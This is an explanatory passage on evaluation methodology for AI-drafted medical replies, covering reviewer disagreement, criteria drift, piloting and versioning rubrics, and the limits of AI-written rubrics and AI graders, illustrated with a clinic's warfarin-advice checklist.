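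General strictness explains little of this disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the verdicts. How often a physician answers "met" has a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points, so a lenient physician and a strict one could easily differ by 13 points. Removing these differences entirely would make individual reviewers fairer, but it would lower the share of splits by only about one percentage point (twice the variance between physicians, or 2 × 0.0043), so most of the splits would remain.

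The criterion the physicians were applying explained another 15.8% of the variation, mainly because answers meet some criteria more often than others. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% as noise in the physicians' judgements. That overstates the noise, because their model doesn't separate it from differences in quality between the answers, and the physicians often agreed on which answers were good and which were bad.

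Missing information was a better predictor of splits. Physicians split in 28.0% of cases where other physicians had marked the conversation as missing context or ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Where the medicine was uncertain but the information was complete, the figure was 13.4%. Perhaps physicians can agree that an answer should admit medical uncertainty, but not on what to assume about a patient they know too little about. This is another reason to show nurses the full message and medication list, although this kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in splits.

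Agreement is no better among other professions. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts in 44 occupations compare AI-made work, such as reports and spreadsheets, with work by a human professional. The experts weren't told which was which, although they could sometimes recognize the AI's work by its stylistic habits. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

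The researchers recorded 1 if a grader preferred the AI's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with scores *H*₁ and *H*₂, agreement was

1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

Opposite preferences count as 0 agreement, and a preference paired with a tie counts as 0.5. Average agreement was 70.8% between people and 65.7% between people and an AI grader.

These percentages are not corrected for chance. Two graders who tossed a coin and never called a tie would score 50%, and two who chose at random among all three answers would score 56%. A correction like kappa's would turn 70.8% into 0.42 in the first case and 0.34 in the second. The right figure depends on how often the graders chose each answer, but it is probably not far from HealthBench's. Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa and Krippendorff's alpha less suitable because their scores are ordered, but this is a weak reason not to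 correct for chance, since alpha and weighted kappa can both handle ordered scores.

Reviewers may apply narrower criteria more consistently. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), patient actors consulted doctors and two AI systems, with two different actors playing each of ten scenarios. Researchers checked whether the doctors and systems ranked in the same order with both actors, on a measure where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Items written for the specific case scored between 0.55 and 0.92. Broad ratings varied more, and those for explaining clearly and addressing the patient's concerns had poor consistency. The conversations also differed between actors, so not all of the inconsistency came from the ratings.

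### Agreement within a group and between groups

Reviewers on a well-calibrated team can still score differently from other teams. Lee and colleagues tested this with six pairs of researchers, who scored chatbot replies on appropriateness, information content and human-likeness. All the pairs started from the same one-sentence definitions, but each worked out its own rules for difficult cases. Lee and colleagues compare this to common law, in which courts in different countries build up different precedents.

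The rules soon diverged. For information content, one pair looked at how specific a reply was, while another counted its sentences and checked its facts. Some pairs judged human-likeness from the reply alone, but others also considered the conversation and gave a low score to a reply that merely repeated what the other speaker had said. Researchers agreed more within pairs than between them, except on appropriateness, which everyone understood in much the same way.

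The crowdworkers then applied the finished guidelines. Those using Group 4's guidelines agreed fairly well with one another, but much less with those using another group's guidelines.

| Kappa between workers who used | Appropriateness | Information content | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 4's guidelines | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Group 4's and Group 3's | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Group 4's and Group 5's | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
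| Group 4's and Group 6's | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The divergence did not appear in every case. On appropriateness, agreement between workers using Group 5's guidelines and workers using Group 6's was 0.57, higher than the agreement within either set. The study also had only two researchers in each group, all of them co-authors. It is still a good reason to distrust a high kappa from a single team, especially on a quality that people don't already understand in the same way.

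Suppose two branches of the clinic calibrate separately. One decides that "speak to your care team" satisfies criterion 4, which requires a pharmacist or doctor, and the other decides it doesn't. Reviewers within each branch can have excellent agreement while the two branches treat identical replies differently. The branches would discover this if they exchanged 50 drafts a month and compared verdicts by criterion. They would still need a pharmacist to decide which reading serves patients better.

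### Should disagreement be removed?

The case for a single standard is strongest where a verdict affects someone who didn't choose the reviewer. A patient on warfarin should not receive riskier advice because a more lenient nurse was reviewing it. A single standard also makes mistakes correctable, because nobody can show that a verdict was wrong if every verdict counts as a legitimate opinion. The HealthBench results give some support to a single standard, since reviewers disagreed more often when information was missing but not when there was real medical uncertainty.

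Opponents of forced consensus reply that some questions have no single right answer. Kraus and Kroll distinguish three kinds of task. Counting the words in a document has one correct result, so disagreement is an error. Guidelines can define what to look for in a photograph, but some pictures remain ambiguous. Deciding whether a remark is sexist draws on people's own beliefs and experience, and the researchers want to keep disagreement on such tasks as information. As with the categories of television violence, strict rules can produce consistent labels that no longer reflect what the public thinks.

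Majority votes can also hide a minority view almost completely. Suppose 20% of patients find a reply condescending and the clinic asks a random panel of patients. The chance that a majority objects is about 10% with a panel of three and about 1% with a panel of eleven. Adding reviewers makes the majority verdict more reliable, but it also makes the clinic less likely to learn that one patient in five took offence.

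Neither argument works for every criterion. Kraus and Kroll themselves reject treating every answer as valid, because people make careless mistakes in subjective tasks too. The right approach depends on the criterion, as it does when choosing between prescriptive and descriptive instructions. Reviewers need one standard for the ibuprofen warning, while patients may differ on whether a reply sounds cold.

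The difficult cases are disagreements about values that still need one outcome. Two pharmacists may agree on the risk of bleeding from a single ibuprofen tablet but disagree about whether a patient in severe pain should be free to accept it. The clinic can't give both answers, so it has to choose a policy. It can still record that a competent pharmacist dissented and why, which will be useful if the policy is reviewed.

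### Adjudication, "cannot decide" and the spread

In adjudication, someone with more expertise or authority settles a split. A good adjudication explains the result, whereas a third vote only breaks the tie. The pharmacist should judge the draft before seeing the nurses' answers, then read their reasons and write a short ruling. If the pharmacist finds that one nurse overlooked a sentence, the split came from a slip and needs no new rule. The clinic should also keep the original answers, because a file with only final verdicts makes the reviewers look unanimous.

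Adjudicators can have odd standards of their own. If one pharmacist settles every disagreement, the nurses may learn to predict that pharmacist's rulings, and agreement will rise whether or not the rulings are sound. A second pharmacist could judge a sample of the disagreements without seeing the first pharmacist's rulings.

A "cannot decide" answer works like the "unsure" that criterion 5 already allows, but it would be more useful with a reason. A nurse could choose "information missing", "criterion unclear" or "more than one answer is defensible". If information is missing, someone needs to ask the patient. If the criterion is unclear, someone needs to rule on what it means. If several answers are defensible, the pharmacist may have to make a policy decision. The draft stays on hold in all three cases.

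A tired nurse can also use the option to avoid making a decision. If one nurse uses it on 15% of drafts and the others on 3%, the clinic should have a colleague judge some of the same drafts. If the colleague judges them easily, the nurse may need more practice. But a nurse who never uses the option may be guessing, so a quota would do more harm than good.

Reporting the spread means publishing how many reviewers gave each answer instead of only the most common one. A reply that five out of five people find friendly and one that three out of five do both pass by majority, but a developer would want to be able to tell them apart. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend reporting an AI system's results separately for cases where experts agreed and cases where they didn't, so that siding with a minority of physicians doesn't count as a plain error.

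This takes more than two reviewers per item. Two physicians chosen at random will split on a case 18% of the time if 10% of physicians would dissent, and 50% of the time if physicians are evenly divided. One split therefore can't show whether dissent is rare or widespread. The clinic could have five people rate the tone of 50 replies each quarter and report the full counts, while a single nurse continues to check each warfarin draft against the agreed standard.

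## Piloting and revising the instructions

The clinic has already rewritten criterion 1 several times, and more gaps will turn up once nurses start using the instructions.

### Criteria drift

People need criteria to judge outputs, and those criteria change as they judge. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes this as criteria drift, based on a study of nine practitioners who build products with language models. Each had up to 40 minutes with a tool that turns written criteria into automatic checks. A model had to name up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets. Participants marked its outputs as good or bad, and the tool looked for checks that matched their grades.

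Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied on this, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

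Looking at outputs before choosing criteria helps, but it doesn't stop the criteria from drifting. Two participants graded between 5 and 10 outputs first and found this useful, and another thought the tool should make everyone look at 20. Even those who graded first refined their criteria later. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, and they compare the process to a court of law, where new cases keep coming in. A study of nine volunteers in one short session can't show whether they are right. The clinic's medical criteria will probably settle sooner than its criteria for tone, because the facts about warfarin change slowly.

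### Criteria written before and after seeing outputs

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users to each write criteria for three tasks in nutrition or algebra teaching. They wrote a first set from the task alone, then revised it or added to it after reading three AI answers. Five language models did the same.

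The experts' first criteria drew on knowledge that wasn't in the task. For example, one dietitian wanted any recommended cereal to contain less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. Lay users cared more about layout and plain wording. The models' criteria mostly restated the task.

After reading the answers, both experts and lay users added criteria for what was wrong or missing. One dietitian, for example, added a ban on diets they considered unsuitable after an answer recommended them. But all the groups also began to ask for features that the answers happened to have, such as clear headings and lists. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether the text was understandable before seeing any answers, but wrote an average of 4.2 each afterwards.

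Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is genuine drift and how much is overfitting, where criteria fit the particular answers on the screen too closely. They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs, which conflicts with the advice to look at 20 first. The clinic can do both if a pharmacist writes criteria from patients' messages and nurses then try them on drafts. Neither study tested which order leads to more accurate verdicts.

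### The trouble with fixed and changing criteria

If the clinic never changes its criteria, it will miss real faults. Suppose a patient writes, "I took two ibuprofen last night. Was that all right?" A draft can meet all five criteria without addressing the tablets the patient has already taken. A nurse might notice this and raise it under the general question about harm, but no item on the checklist covers it.

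If the criteria change midway, early and late verdicts no longer measure the same thing. The changes can also favour a result that somebody wants, even if nobody means to cheat. The two participants who relaxed "all" to "most" were fitting their criterion to what the model did. A manager who hopes to keep a drafting system could likewise relax every criterion it fails.

Standards can shift even when the text stays the same. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 scientists rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. One idea, written by a person, appeared both times, and the reliability of its ratings was only 0.59. Between the two rounds, the team tuned an AI system to the first set of ratings. The system's apparent improvement disappeared when the team corrected for the change in the repeated idea's ratings. That change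 averaged only 0.44 points out of 10 and could have been chance, so the correction is also uncertain. But the team would have had no reason to doubt the improvement without the repeated idea.

### A procedure for revising and freezing a version

The clinic can let its criteria develop in a pilot and then hold them still while it counts results.

1. Choose a pilot batch of about 50 drafts, including some difficult ones.
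2. Have two nurses and a pharmacist judge every draft alone.
3. Sort the disagreements by cause.
4. Make one edit that deals with one cause.
5. Test the edit on a fresh batch.
6. When the text works well enough, freeze it with a version number and a date.
7. After any later change, judge earlier drafts again before comparing results.

The pilot tests the instructions, whereas a calibration meeting trains the nurses. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), a manual for labelling Chinese court decisions, therefore advises against treating pilot labels as usable data. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) also used about 50 items to find missing rules before the main work began.

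Sorting matters because a new rule can't fix every disagreement. For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), three people labelled arguments that leave something unstated. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.018 on the first set to 0.454 on the third as the researchers added rules, most sharply after they limited the task to controversial content. But one annotator remained inconsistent, especially towards the end of each set, which suggests tiredness or overload. The researchers left that person out of the final work.

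Making one edit at a time shows what each edit does, including any harm. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes a test on only ten documents in which an edit to an AI annotator's guidelines reduced one type of error from seven cases to one. The refinements also introduced new false positives. A clinic that made six edits at once would struggle to tell which one caused such errors.

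The batch must be fresh because people remember the answers to the old one. In training for *DeliChess* (2026), a collection of discussions about chess puzzles, 12 candidates matched the reference labels 65% of the time at first, and 92% after they had seen the reference and revised their labels for the same material. *DeliChess* warns that the second figure doesn't measure independent agreement.

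Instructions can seem clearer than they are if the same people judge every batch, even when each batch is new. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two annotators updated their guidelines between three new batches, and their agreement on the type of error rose from 63% to 69% to 76%. Both were co-authors, so they may have relied on their memory of earlier discussions. The clinic's pilot should include a nurse who took no part in the discussions, since future nurses will have only the written instructions.

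There is no firm rule for when to stop piloting. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) suggests that two rounds are usually enough, but bases this on experience, not an experiment. Another sign, from *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, is how rarely all the annotators disagree with one another. After the pilot, all five gave different labels on only about 1% of items, so the paper concludes that the remaining disagreement was probably not due to unclear guidelines. This argument is weak because a rule with two possible readings would split five people three to two, and the 1% figure doesn't count such splits.

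High agreement isn't enough either. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed chatbot answers over successive rounds became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. That is why the pharmacist judges the pilot drafts too.

Whoever approves an edit to the criteria should not know which system wrote the drafts, and should record the reason for the edit before anyone calculates how it changes the pass rate. This makes it harder to adjust the criteria to get a preferred result. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends a log with the date, version and agreement figures, which helps to tell real improvement from random variation.

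Once the version is frozen, nurses can still use the question about harm to report unexpected faults to the pharmacist. The clinic saves these faults for the next version, but if one is too dangerous to wait, the clinic issues a new version at once.

### One round on the warfarin checklist

Suppose two nurses judge the same 50 drafts on criterion 4, which requires the draft to direct the patient to a pharmacist or doctor. They agree on 38 drafts and disagree on 12.

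| Cause of the split | Drafts | What the clinic does |
|---|---|---|
| The draft says only "ask your care team" | 8 | Edits the criterion |
| One nurse overlooked a sentence | 3 | Leaves the text alone |
| The draft mentions a pharmacist only as a place to buy paracetamol | 1 | Saves it for a later edit |

The pharmacist rules that "your care team" isn't enough, because a patient who attends several clinics may not know whom to call. The clinic adds one line: "Answer no if the draft refers the patient to 'your care team'."

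The nurses agree on 46 of 50 new drafts. Agreement has risen from 76% to 92%, but with batches this small, the true improvement could be anywhere from about 2 to 30 percentage points. The drafts that the edit was meant to settle, those that name only the care team, are more informative. The nurses split on eight of nine in the first batch and on one of eight in the new batch.

The edit also causes a new problem. Two drafts say, "Ask your care team, such as your pharmacist," and one nurse fails them because the new line appears to require it. The clinic changes the line to "Answer no if the draft names only 'your care team'" and tests it on another fresh batch. The nurses and the pharmacist now agree on all drafts of this kind, so the clinic freezes the text as version 2.

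The clinic then wants to know whether a new drafting system, installed in March, is better than the old one. Nurses accepted 880 of 1,000 drafts in January under version 1 and 870 of 1,000 in March under version 2. These rates aren't directly comparable because version 2 is stricter. A program therefore finds the accepted January drafts that mention a care team, and a nurse judges them again under version 2. Sixty of them had already failed criterion 2 or 3 and now fail criterion 4 as well, so the acceptance rule rejects them for having two failures. This lowers January's acceptance rate to 82%, which makes the new system better by 5 points.

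If a program can't find the affected drafts, the clinic can judge a random sample again. If 6 of 200 verdicts change, the share that would change across all the drafts is probably between 1% and 6%. The nurses' own standards may also have shifted since January, as the scientists' ratings may have. To isolate the effect of the wording, the clinic can have some nurses use version 1 and others version 2 on the same drafts in the same week.

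### Rubrics written by AI

An AI system can draft criteria in seconds, and people often like the results, but their approval doesn't show that the criteria lead to correct verdicts. When Shankar and colleagues observed nine practitioners using such a tool, eight were pleasantly surprised by its suggestions.

For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of AI answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Experts wrote a rubric for each pair, a short list of yes-or-no criteria based only on the user's request. For 100 of the pairs, two people and Google's Gemini model each tried to pick the better answer, using either the experts' rubric or one Gemini had written.

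| Who judged | Accuracy with human-written rubrics | Accuracy with Gemini-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

People using the model-written rubrics did only slightly better than the 50% they would get by guessing. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric rewarded an answer that asked for the rate, while a model-written one rewarded an answer that assumed 3% and calculated the savings. A model might similarly write a criterion that requires an answer to give a dose when the patient hasn't said which medicine they mean.

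The test had only two human evaluators. Nobody judged the pairs without a rubric, so the test can't show whether Gemini's rubrics misled people or merely failed to help. The researchers also favoured difficult pairs, such as ones where the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary work.

More recent results are mixed. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) describes a system that uses expert guidance to write rubrics for financial research. Scores from its rubrics track those from expert rubrics at least about as closely as the best competing system's scores do. The competing systems often named what to check but left out the correct value. *SoK* (2026), a review of how to grade legal answers, concludes that generated rubrics have fallen short in comparisons so far and that nobody yet knows whether expert review can close the gap at an acceptable cost.

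*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) found that model-written rubrics are better for detecting damaged answers than for defining good ones. When researchers altered answers to fail an expert's rubric, the answers also failed 40% to 65% of the model-written criteria they had previously passed. But when researchers altered answers to pass every model-written criterion, scores on the expert's rubric rose detectably for only one of the three rubric-writing models, by just 11%. A draft that passes a model-written rubric may therefore still be poor.

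Expert revision takes time. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents on PowerPoint tasks, language models drafted the rubrics and six people revised them in two rounds. The rubrics took about 150 hours of human work. The team then tried a sample of the rubrics on solutions of known quality, much as FrontierCode did. The clinic's pharmacist should write the medical criteria first and only then ask a model what is missing, so that its suggestions don't narrow the pharmacist's thinking.

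### Clarifying a rubric for AI graders

A clinic might hope to revise its criteria without the pharmacist by having several AI graders find the unclear ones and another model rewrite them. Han and Kim (2026) tested this approach in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five AI graders from three companies. An editing model with no access to human ratings rewrote the parts of each rubric on which the graders disagreed most.

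For news summaries, agreement among the graders rose from an alpha of 0.577 to 0.646. The same kind of edits to other parts of the rubric left alpha at 0.572, so disagreement had correctly shown which parts to edit. But the graders' agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and general chat, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

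The editing model could make an ambiguous line clear, but it couldn't determine which reading the experts intended. In the clinic, a model could have chosen either reading of "your care team", and the graders would have agreed with one another in both cases. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to locate unclear lines, then using human labels or the original instructions to decide what those lines should mean. Their experiment involved only AI graders, but two nurses who settle a disagreement without asking the pharmacist could also agree on the wrong reading.

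*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) examines which rubric edits bring AI graders into closer agreement with human graders. Two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, scored school essays and judged whether AI answers followed instructions. Only the models received the edited rubrics, and the human scores came from existing datasets, so the study doesn't show how the edits would affect human graders.

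Examples and context usually helped GPT-4o. On word choice in one set of essays, they raised its agreement with people from 0.45 to 0.55, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. For Llama, the same additions lowered agreement from 0.55 to 0.51. Asking about each criterion in a separate request helped more consistently. When GPT-4o answered all the questions at once on the instruction-following task, it was strongly biased towards "yes" and its agreement with people was 0.17. When it answered them separately, agreement was 0.46.

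Huynh and colleagues also conclude that complex rubrics tend to lower agreement. The evidence for this is weaker than for separate requests because the essay tasks they compared also differed in other ways.

### Different texts for nurses and AI graders

Of these experiments on rubrics, only the *RubricBench* test had people apply both versions of the text. It suggests that good criteria help both people and AI graders, but the best way to present them may differ. An AI grader can judge each criterion in a new request, with no memory of its last answer, while a nurse would have to reread the draft for each criterion and would still remember the earlier answers. The AI grader can also receive every ruling and example each time, but a nurse needs a short checklist and guidelines to consult.

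AI graders can also misread text in unexpected ways. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of medical criteria, which should have reversed every verdict, but only 17% of verdicts changed in one set and 32% in another. Han and Kim describe a criterion that an answer meets only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. Two of their graders passed an answer that consisted entirely of questions, one of them after correctly explaining why it should fail. People can misread negatives too, but a nurse who had just given that explanation would be unlikely to pass the answer.

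The clinic should therefore keep one set of rulings and write two texts from it, one for the nurses and one for the AI grader. It can test both on the same drafts, which the pharmacist has already judged, and give each text its own version number. If the pharmacist changes the ruling on "your care team", the clinic must edit and retest both texts. If only the AI grader misreads a line, the nurses' text can stay as it is.
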